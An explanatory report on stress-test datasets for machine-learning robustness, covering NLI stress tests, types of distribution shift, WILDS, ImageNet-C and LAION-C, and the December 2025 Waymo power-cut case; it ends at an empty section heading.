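# Stress-Test Datasets for Out-of-Distribution Robustness

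## What a stress-test dataset is

A stress-test dataset is a labelled set of test cases produced differently from a model's training data, to find the conditions under which the model performs poorly. Researchers build these datasets for image classifiers, language models, medical software and other machine-learning systems, which learn from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Developers usually test such systems on held-out data. They gather one set of examples, train the model on most of it and score the model on the rest. A high score on held-out data is good evidence that the model will perform well on more data of the same sort, but much weaker evidence that it will perform well on other data.

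A language model that Nie and Bansal built in 2017 illustrates the gap. Its task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). The standard dataset, MultiNLI, came from crowdworkers who read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three relations. The model scored 74.2% on held-out MultiNLI pairs, compared with 33% for random guessing. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, then added the words "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis. Adding a tautology doesn't change whether a statement is true, so every correct answer stayed the same, but the model's accuracy fell to 47.2%. It scored 15.1% on another test, which paired a sentence with a copy that had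 one word replaced by its antonym ("I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story").

The held-out pairs could not have shown this, because crowdworkers following the same instructions wrote both them and the training pairs. Models trained on MultiNLI learn that a hypothesis sharing many words with its premise is probably entailed, and this cue works equally well on both sets. A model that counts shared words can therefore score about as well as one that compares meanings. The extra words "and true is true" lower the overlap, and the models answer "neutral" more often. For five of the six models that Naik and colleagues tested, wrong "neutral" answers rose from 33–39% of all errors to 74–86%. For Nie and Bansal's model, they rose only from 33.2% to 43.2%, which means that about half of its additional errors were wrong "neutral" answers, so word overlap does not fully explain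 that model's extra errors.

A closer look at the held-out data would not have helped much either. Two simple baseline models averaged 67% on the MultiNLI pairs that annotators had marked as involving antonyms, but scored 13.2% and 6.3% on the antonym stress test. Nie and Bansal's model scored 74.8% on MultiNLI's second held-out set, which is drawn from genres of writing that the training data lack. Crowdworkers had done the same task for that set, so the cue remained despite the new topics.

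### Generating processes and shifts

A dataset's generating process is everything that determines which examples enter it and what they look like: the source, collection, filtering, editing and labelling. Data are in-distribution if they come from the same generating process as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The training data's generating process yields a probability distribution P over pairs of input x and label y, and the stress test's generating process yields a distribution P′. A distribution shift is any difference between P and P′.

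In this notation, developers choose a model f to make its expected loss on P small:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. They then estimate the same quantity on fresh draws from P, a procedure that statisticians call i.i.d. evaluation, for "independent and identically distributed". The estimate may be excellent. It still concerns R_P(f), and without further assumptions it puts no limit on the loss under P′.

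The fault can enter at any step. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and it would have done just as well on any held-out portion of the samples. Another company trained a roadside detector for cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the engine but disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

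The three basic shifts differ in which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes, where P(x, y) can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y). In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule from input to label, P(y | x), stays fixed. For example, a classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and is then tested on cartoons. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change while P(x | y) stays fixed. During an epidemic, for example, a larger share of patients have the disease, but each sick patient shows the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for a soft drink, so the same picture of a can gets a different label depending on where the labeller lives.

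Most stress tests change the inputs and keep the labelling rule, because a lower score counts against a model only if the model could have been expected to answer correctly. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a shift could in principle leave every input unchanged and swap all the labels, so that cats are called "dogs", and no model trained on the old labels could cope. Builders can also change more than they intended. Every pair in the antonym test is labelled "contradiction", whereas MultiNLI mixes all three labels, so the test combines a covariate shift with a label shift. The 15.1% should therefore be compared with the model's accuracy on ordinary contradiction pairs, not with its overall 74.2%.

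### Contracts, and three ways to test them

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as establishing a contract, a guarantee about the model's average performance on future data from P. They took the term from Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people always trust an AI system to do something in particular, and that no one can discuss whether the trust is warranted until that something is explicit. A contract can cover accuracy, fairness between groups of users, or resilience to attack. It also depends on context. A medical classifier may perform strongly on samples like its training data and poorly on samples with rare features, even though the contract looks the same in both cases.

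D'Amour and colleagues define a contract as an explicit statement of how a model should behave, and a stress test as an attempt to prove that statement false with specially designed inputs. The contract behind Naik and colleagues' first test might be that adding a tautology to the hypothesis does not change the predicted relation, and the model broke it. Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the model may satisfy the contract only on the inputs tested. When Naik and colleagues retrained a simple model on examples ending in "and false is not true", its accuracy with that phrase rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but its accuracy with "green is not red" was only 49.0%. The retrained model had learned to ignore one phrase, and a tester who used only that phrase would have wrongly concluded that it ignored tautologies in general.

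D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. One is the stratified test, which divides an ordinary test set into groups by some feature and scores each group separately. The model should perform similarly in all groups. They applied this test to a classifier of skin conditions, grouping the examples by the patients' skin type. A stratified test needs no new data because it only filters the original set, but it is limited to the examples in that set. Here the set had 2,619 examples of skin type III and 109 of type V, too few for a reliable result on type V.

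A shifted test draws a new test set from a distribution P′ that differs from P in a specified way, and compares the average score on P′ with the average score on P. One way to build the new set is to apply a transformation T to each input x and keep its label y, which gives pairs (T(x), y). Another is to change the instrument that records the inputs. For example, D'Amour and colleagues tested a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It had been trained on images from four types of camera, and they scored it on 287 images from a fifth.

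However, if a change to the inputs turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the average score stays the same. A contrastive test detects such changes by comparing the model's output on each base input with its outputs on one or more altered versions of that input. D'Amour and colleagues did this with a model that rates how similar two sentences are. They had the model compare a short sentence about a doctor walking with the same sentence about a woman, then with the same sentence about a man, and subtracted the second rating from the first. If the model associates doctors with neither sex, the difference should be zero on average. The tester doesn't need to know the correct similarity of any pair, only how the two ratings should relate. D'Amour and colleagues used all three kinds of test mainly to show that models that differ only in the random numbers used in training can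 score alike on held-out data but differently on stress tests.

### Where the practice came from

Engineers have long stress-tested systems by running them beyond their normal operating capacity to find weaknesses and check that they meet their specification. Naik and colleagues borrowed the term, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in language inference data and models, credits them with introducing it to that field. Earlier, in 2017, Jia and Liang had added a distracting sentence to the end of reading-comprehension passages. Naik and colleagues objected that such an addition could change the correct answer in an inference task, and that the resulting fall in accuracy would not show which ability the model lacked.

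They began by reading 100 pairs that Nie and Bansal's model had misclassified and sorting them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29%, negation for 13%, missing knowledge of the world for 12%, antonyms for 5% and reasoning with numbers for 4%, while 26% were unexplained. They then wrote programs to generate thousands of examples of each cause that a program could handle, with one test per cause. They left out cases that people found ambiguous, because no one could reasonably demand a correct answer. Human annotators checked samples of the output. On the number test, at least two of three annotators agreed with the program's label in 91% of cases and judged 98% of the reasoning trivial for a person, while the best of the six models scored 31.3%, below chance. The antonym labels were less reliable, at 86% agreement. Other groups soon built their own tests. In 2019, for example, McCoy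 and colleagues generated HANS from sentence patterns, arranged so that the word cues in the training data no longer point to the right label.

In computer vision, the practice developed around ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers released ImageNet-C, which adds digital corruptions such as noise and simulated snow; ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings; and ImageNet-A, a selection of photographs that a classifier got wrong. These datasets use some or all of ImageNet's categories, so anyone with an ImageNet classifier can test it on them without further training. CS 182's *Distribution shift* (2022), a lecture from a deep-learning course at Berkeley, describes such datasets as simulating extreme or highly unusual events, or stressors. In this report, a stressor is any condition that a stress test changes, such as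 fog or an irrelevant clause. The lecture questions whether these datasets represent the shifts that practitioners face, and presents alongside them WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, such as medical images from a hospital not represented in the training data.

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) called for benchmarks that go further by finding a system's breaking points, meaning how strong a stressor must be before performance drops below an acceptable level. They also favoured "wild" shifts, which cause large losses of accuracy, over "mild" ones. Their example was a driving system, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, and disregard one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each of these cases is rare, but an error in any of them can be fatal.

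Hendrycks and colleagues also asked for events that are challenging even for humans, citing the financial crisis of 2008 and COVID-19. Naik and colleagues instead used tests that people find easy, which is why a model's failures on them count against it. When a test is hard for people too, its makers can't get the correct answers by asking a few annotators. They need another source, such as the recorded outcome of a real event or a simulation whose rules determine the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend simulated data, provided that it reproduces the structure of real rare events.

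Testers now apply the method to much stronger models. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can lower average performance by up to about 21%, and that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. *REST* (2025) increases the number of problems in a single prompt. As the number grows, reasoning models do worse on the later problems, and even DeepSeek-R1 leaves some out. *StressWeb* (2026) disrupts the websites on which AI agents carry out tasks. Stress can also raise a score. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 correctly answered 66.3% of 175 medical questions that included images, and 90.9% after the testers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. This is probably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out, and such questions partly measure skill at eliminating wrong answers.

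### What stress testing is not

Two neighbouring problems share much of the vocabulary of stress testing. One is detecting unusual inputs, which researchers call anomaly detection or, confusingly, out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores each input for how unusual it is. CS 182 presents a simple version based on the classifier's confidence: the score is −max_k p(y = k | x), so an input scores higher when the model is less confident in its top answer. To evaluate a detector, researchers can train a model on photographs of animals and vehicles and then show it house numbers. None of the classifier's labels is correct for a house number, but the evaluation only checks whether the detector flags it. In a stress test, every input has a correct answer, and the tester checks whether the model gives it. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a detector when anomalies are rare, because a detector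 that flags nothing is 99% accurate on 99 normal inputs and one anomaly.

The other is the search for adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that fool a model. In the standard form, an attacker looks for a perturbation δ, smaller than some bound ε, such that f(x + δ) is wrong. The perturbation may look like noise, but the attacker computes it against a particular model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat "carefully crafted and deceptive threats" separately from unpredictable accidents. A stress test mostly concerns the accidents, and its changes are usually easy to see, such as fog over a whole picture or the words "and true is true" in a text.

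The line between stress-test sets and adversarial sets is not perfectly sharp. Naik and colleagues call their examples adversarial, and they studied one model's errors before choosing their stressors, although they then added the same words to every pair without consulting any model. ANLI, another language inference set, went further: people rewrote each hypothesis until a current model got it wrong. Such sets still count as stress tests because each item is an ordinary sentence or photograph with a label that people can check, and because the same fixed set can be used to test any model.

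Makers of stress tests have five main routes to their data, which differ in the step of the generating process that they change.

| Route | What the makers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distort | Alter existing test examples and keep their labels | ImageNet-C |
| Collect | Gather new examples under different conditions | ObjectNet |
| Select | Keep the examples that a chosen model gets wrong | ImageNet-A |
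| Generate by rule | Produce examples and labels from patterns or templates | HANS |
| Simulate or withhold | Simulate rare conditions, or keep real ones out of the training data | WILDS |

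## Choosing what to stress and how hard

A stress test begins with a particular use of the model. "Detects stop signs" is too vague to test. "Tells a driverless taxi, from one photograph taken by its front camera, whether it must stop for a sign" specifies the input, the decision and the people a mistake could hurt. The builder must then decide what could change in that use, what the model should do when it changes, how severe the change may become before no correct answer exists, and what score counts as failure. It is best to write these decisions down before gathering data, because someone who has already seen the scores can easily set a pass level to suit a favoured model.

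Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, offer a systematic way to list what could change. They treat the training data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries:

P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d,

where P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the training data. In use, the model may meet a domain whose share was zero, such as a new hospital, or the old domains in new proportions. Changes can also combine. One of their classifiers identifies land use from satellite images, and its accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the images also came from later years than the training data. A tester who varied the region alone would have found nothing.

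The next choice is the contract, which specifies how the model should respond. Usually the model should answer correctly, but under some contracts it may abstain or refer the case to a person, as when a tumour classifier refers an unclear image to a pathologist. Such a contract also needs a limit on referrals, because a model that refers everything never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues warn that a chosen abstention rate is difficult to maintain under a distribution shift. The experts may therefore receive far more cases than they planned for when the cases are hardest.

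A stress test is too severe once the input no longer determines the answer. Some of the wildlife photographs in WILDS are past this point. Motion-triggered cameras take pictures in bursts, and some ecologists give every picture in a burst the same label, so an empty or dark frame can be labeled with an animal that nobody could see in it. A simple check is to have several people label examples at each severity level and to stop increasing the severity when they no longer agree, unless another source, such as a map, supplies the answer.

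The choice of score can determine whether a test reveals a failure. On cameras not used in training, a species classifier's accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 score fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Macro F1 combines missed and false identifications for each species, then averages over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. Koh and colleagues preferred it because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor.

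### A specification for stop signs

Hendrycks and colleagues list unusual stop signs but do not turn the list into a test. The model in the taxi described above can answer "stop", "no stop" or "unsure", and "unsure" makes the car slow down and seek more information. A test specification for this model might look like this, with illustrative severity steps and pass levels.

| Stressor | Severity steps | Correct behaviour | Pass level |
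|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted sign on a post | 15°, 45°, 90° | Stop | At most 1% missed at each step |
| Partly hidden sign on a post | 25%, 50%, 75% of its face covered | Stop; at 75%, "unsure" also passes | At most 1% missed at each step |
| Sign made of LEDs | All lit, a quarter dark, half dark | Stop | At most 1% missed at each step |
| Sign printed on a shirt | Small print, chest-wide print, chest-wide print on someone standing at a junction | Disregard the sign | At most 5% needless stops at each step |
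| Upside-down sign in an officer's hand | Officer in plain view, officer half hidden, only a hand in view | Disregard the sign and follow the officer; with only a hand in view, "unsure" | At most 5% needless stops at the first two steps; at least 95% "unsure" at the last |

The stressors in the first three rows change the picture but not the right answer. Those in the last two change the right answer, so a builder who alters a photograph x to get T(x) can't simply keep the old label y. For example, a stop sign that has slipped round on its post still means "stop", even upside down, but one that an officer holds upside down does not. A program that rotated both kinds of sign and kept their labels would mislabel the officer's.

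The last two rows also expose a model that relies on a shortcut. A model that stops for every red octagon would score perfectly on the first three rows, and one that ignores every odd-looking sign would score perfectly on the shirts. An average over the whole table could hide either fault, so each row needs its own pass level.

The levels differ because a missed sign can kill someone, while a needless stop usually causes a delay of a few seconds, although it can also cause a rear-end collision. The levels also determine how large the dataset must be. A model that misses 1% of signs would miss none in 299 randomly chosen photographs about 5% of the time, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. A builder who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs at least 299 photographs at each step, and more if the model misses any. A taxi company would probably demand a far lower rate, and each tenfold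 reduction requires about ten times as many photographs.

### Representative shifts and extreme events

Researchers disagree about which stressors are worth testing. Koh and colleagues argue for testing the shifts that practitioners encounter. Many benchmarks at the time used recoloured handwritten digits, or tested models on photographs after training them on cartoons. These shifts are easy to control, but a model that handles them may still fail on data from a new hospital. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field. They required that each shift substantially lower performance and come from a realistic use, and that the training data contain something from which a model could learn to cope.

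Their tumour dataset meets all three. It contains small patches from images of lymph-node tissue at five Dutch hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Models trained on three of the hospitals scored 93.2% on other patches from the same slides and 70.3% on patches from the fifth hospital. Koh and colleagues then moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the images were not simply too hard to classify. Models that estimate household wealth from satellite images similarly did worse in countries missing from their training data. The correlation between estimate and survey was 0.60 when the training data included the test countries and 0.45 when it did not. These results describe the models of 2020 and 2021, but they show that a representative test can measure the loss to expect from a particular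 kind of move, such as to a new hospital.

Hendrycks and colleagues want tests of events outside past experience, because developers have reasons to make systems fairly robust but few reasons to prepare them for unprecedented catastrophes. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. Data from earlier trading days would not have contained those prices, because the systems' own trades helped produce them. WILDS leaves out such feedback loops.

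The disagreement is mostly about whether to include shifts that a model could not learn to handle from its training data. Koh and colleagues exclude them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in effect, that these shifts will still occur in practice. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different purposes. A researcher comparing training methods needs a problem that a better method could solve, while someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know where it fails, even if no current method would help.

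The expected harm from a system makes the difference more exact:

H = Σ_s p(s) e(s) c(s),

where p(s) is how often condition s occurs, e(s) is how often the model fails under it, and c(s) is what a failure costs. A representative test estimates e(s) for conditions that are common enough to sample. An extreme test estimates e(s) where p(s) is tiny or unknown and c(s) is large. It can show that a failure exists and how severe the stressor must be to cause it, but it can't show how often the failure will happen.

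Even tests meant to be representative can be skewed by how they are chosen. The tumour test used the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. On the fourth, which was also absent from the training data, the same models scored 84.9%, partly because Koh and colleagues had used that hospital to decide when to stop training. The models' score at another hospital could fall between these two results or outside them. WILDS also omits realistic shifts that did little harm. In one driving dataset, changes of weather, time and place caused no substantial drop in a model's ability to identify the kinds of object in a picture. WILDS is therefore good evidence that ordinary shifts can be damaging, but it is a poor guide to how often they are.

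### Corner cases that an average hides

Both kinds of test usually produce an average, a practice that Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) object to in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. Average accuracy weights every example equally, so it mostly reflects common cases. It also treats every error as equally bad, which leaves out c(s) in the formula above. Suppose a model errs in 1% of ordinary cases and always fails under a condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and each of those failures does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Its accuracy is 98.9%, but the rare condition accounts for about 99% of the harm.

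*Thinking Beyond Distributions* is a position paper without experiments, but WILDS contains a clear example of the problem. A classifier of toxic online comments was 92.2% accurate overall. When Koh and colleagues scored toxic and harmless comments separately for each demographic identity mentioned, accuracy in the worst group was only 56.0%.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend several habits from software engineering. Software testers write unit tests, which check one small part of a program against behaviour specified in advance, with a criterion for passing or failing. Integration tests check whether the parts work together, since errors can compound in ways that isolated tests don't reveal. Testers also rank failures by severity, so that misidentifying a pedestrian counts for more than misidentifying a can in the road, and they record which tests the system passed. The stop-sign table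 is a set of unit tests, to which Rostamzadeh and colleagues would add context, such as whether a cyclist is crossing in front of the sign. However, they give no rule for setting pass levels, and a list of corner cases covers only the cases its makers thought of.

### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut in San Francisco shows what such a list can miss. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark across it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes to ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that their requests for confirmation spiked and formed a backlog.

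Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to its state regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says not all of these stops were at dark signals, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

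Parts of this account are in dispute. At a March 2026 hearing, the head of the city's emergency department said trouble with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to a loss of mobile reception, while Waymo's filing attributes them to slow replies. Waymo's explanation is more detailed and fits the thousands of successful crossings, but it comes from the company under scrutiny.

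If Waymo is right, a test that showed the model one dark junction at a time would probably have missed the failure. A car that asked for help and waited was behaving as designed, but the design relied on a prompt reply, and whether one came depended on how many other cars were asking. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure".

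A small rise in requests for help can create a growing backlog. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for the whole fleet, according to CBS News, and the fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). If each assistant could answer two requests a minute, together they could answer 140. They would keep up with 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the backlog would grow by ten a minute, and after 28 minutes a new request would wait two minutes for an answer. Single-scene tests could have measured how often a car asks for help at a dark signal. Predicting the backlog also requires the number of cars, the number of dark signals each one meets and the capacity of the assistants, which a single scene doesn't show.

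Waymo needed an integration test in Rostamzadeh and colleagues' sense. The stressor is the number of traffic signals dark at once, and its severity might rise in steps from one junction to a third of the city. Waymo passes if no car blocks a junction for more than two minutes. Waymo says its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so it would have passed a test that stopped at the smaller steps. The full test requires either a simulated fleet or a drill in which the assistants receive a flood of artificial requests. It should also include stopped taxis blocking other taxis, a feedback effect that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, saw in images of the event.

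The scenario was foreseeable. Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for emergencies, and that he and a colleague had called for plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't have to send requests for help. Koopman argues, in Cyprus Mail, that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test, because an earthquake could knock out the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, which could keep Waymo's notification from reaching the cars.

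## Distorting existing examples

The easiest way to make a stress test is to alter existing labelled examples with a program and keep their labels, because nobody has to gather or label new data. Naik and colleagues did this by appending "and true is true" to sentences.

The method assumes that the transformation T leaves the correct answer unchanged and that the answer can still be worked out from the distorted example. The officer's upside-down stop sign violates the first condition, and fog thick enough to hide a sign on a post violates the second.

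### ImageNet-C

Several groups had already tested image classifiers on noise and blur, each with its own choice of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, offered a standard set, so that nobody could pick the corruptions that suited their own model. They started from ImageNet's validation images and wrote an algorithm for each of 15 corruptions in four categories:

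- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in poor light, for example, and frost forms on cold lenses. Where possible, the algorithms vary the effect between images, so each one gets a different fog pattern. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 altered versions of each image.

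Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for setting the strengths, describing the range only as "negligible to pulverizing", so different corruptions at the same severity are not equally difficult. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, misclassified 81.9% of the foggy pictures, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5% of the brightened ones. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rate on each by AlexNet's, then average the 15 ratios to get the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower is better.

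They also ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur does not make a network robust to other types, so a model trained on the test corruptions would look more robust than it was. Researchers can train on other distortions, and can tune their models on four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatters of mud on the lens.

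Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer classifiers made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer mistakes on all images. ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, misclassified 23.9% of clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100%. But corruption raised its error rate slightly more on average than AlexNet's, and it misclassified about 71% of images with Gaussian noise. Larger networks did better; ResNeXt-101's error rate, for example, rose about 80% as much as AlexNet's.

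Testing on many kinds of corruption also showed that denoising images made ResNet-50 less robust overall, which a test using only noise would have missed. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a denoising program on every image before ResNet-50 classified it. This helped with noise, but the mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because the program smoothed away fine detail in images that had no noise.

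### Gains that did not carry over

Researchers soon improved their scores on ImageNet-C through data augmentation, or randomly altering the training images. Augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Researchers usually remove the exact test corruptions from their training data, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. In a small experiment, they trained classifiers on pictures overlaid with shifted copies of themselves, which look like motion blur. These classifiers did much better on motion blur than one trained on clean pictures, although none had been trained on motion blur itself. Training on altered colours brought no gain.

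To measure the resemblance between two transformations, they used a classifier trained with only standard augmentation. Let g(x) be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer when it processes image x. The effect of a transformation t is the average change it makes to that list:

f(t) = E[g(t(x)) − g(x)].

The distance between a set A of training augmentations and a corruption C is then the gap between the corruption's average effect and the nearest augmentation:

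d(A, C) = min_{a ∈ A} ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖, with c drawn from C.

Mintun and colleagues use the nearest augmentation, not the average one, because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. They also compared 512 combinations of augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Smaller distances generally went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions but only 0.27 for brightness.

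If augmentation methods do better on ImageNet-C because their augmentations resemble its corruptions, their gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 candidate corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, and kept them mild enough that people could still interpret the images. They considered only combinations on which a classifier with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. Otherwise, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions, since these also tend to differ most from those in ImageNet-C. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results.

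| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over standard training, old set → new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment (learned mixtures of edits) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 points |
| AugMix (several edits blended together) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 points |

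AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage over standard training on the new corruptions, while AugMix, which produces a wider range of images, keeps more than half. All seven augmentation methods that Mintun and colleagues tested on ImageNet made more errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C. Standard training does equally well on both sets, so the new one is not simply harder. Five other robust models that do not rely mainly on augmentation also showed no consistent decline, and three improved.

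However, the new set is also only one sample of possible corruptions. If it had left out two of its ten (blue noise and checkerboards), AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have scored almost the same as standard training. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) also argues that an estimate of robustness depends heavily on which corruptions the benchmark includes. It counts two corruptions as overlapping when models' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. Benchmark builders could use such a measure to avoid testing the same weakness twice. Mintun and colleagues recommend using some corruptions for tuning and holding back a dissimilar group for the final test. ImageNet-C's four spare corruptions are too similar to its main 15 for this purpose.

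### Stranger distortions for web-trained models

ImageNet contains few blurred or noisy photographs, so these corruptions were new to models trained on it alone. Many later vision models were trained on LAION, a family of huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images that include many such pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of images.

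Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, they easily found pictures that looked like the test images. Current models' average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% as severity rose, while their accuracy on the new set, LAION-C, fell steeply. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how different two collections of images are using features that a neural network extracts from them, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C. The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence than the search or the distance, because they deliberately made LAION-C's strongest distortions hard enough to defeat a model or a person.

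LAION-C has six distortions, chosen from a larger pool because they are too odd to appear often on the web and each tests an ability that matters for recognising objects. Stickers and mosaics, for instance, fill the picture with pieces of other images, so a model has to use the whole picture and ignore misleading details.

Unlike ImageNet-C, LAION-C has a stated rule for setting its five distortion strengths. The strongest level reduces either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized vision model, to guessing, and accuracy falls gradually from near-perfect across the other levels. Li and colleagues also merged 285 of ImageNet's categories into 16 broad ones, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", because people can't choose quickly among hundreds of options. They removed pictures that contained objects from two categories or that required special cultural knowledge. This left 273 images per category,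 which yielded about 131,000 distorted images in total.

Nineteen students took the same test in a darkened cabin, using a chin rest. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they could not learn the ones in the test in advance. They earned a bonus for high accuracy. The students classified 11,400 pictures in total. Each student saw two of the distortions, so only about six people judged each distortion.

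| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
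| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches from other images | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Across all six distortions, the best model, a version of EVA, scored 67.5%. The best person scored 55.2% and the average person 47.0%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, and an older ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues describe this as a reversal, because people had far outperformed models on distorted images a few years earlier.

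The reversal is real for this task, but it does not show that the models recognise objects in general as well as people do. People had 2.5 seconds per picture, which may have lowered their accuracy. Models and people also got different pictures wrong, which suggests that they relied on different cues. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues think that some models then identify the object from the remaining background. Such a model might recognise a boat by the water around it and would probably fail on a boat in a car park.

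### Physical stress in robot scenes

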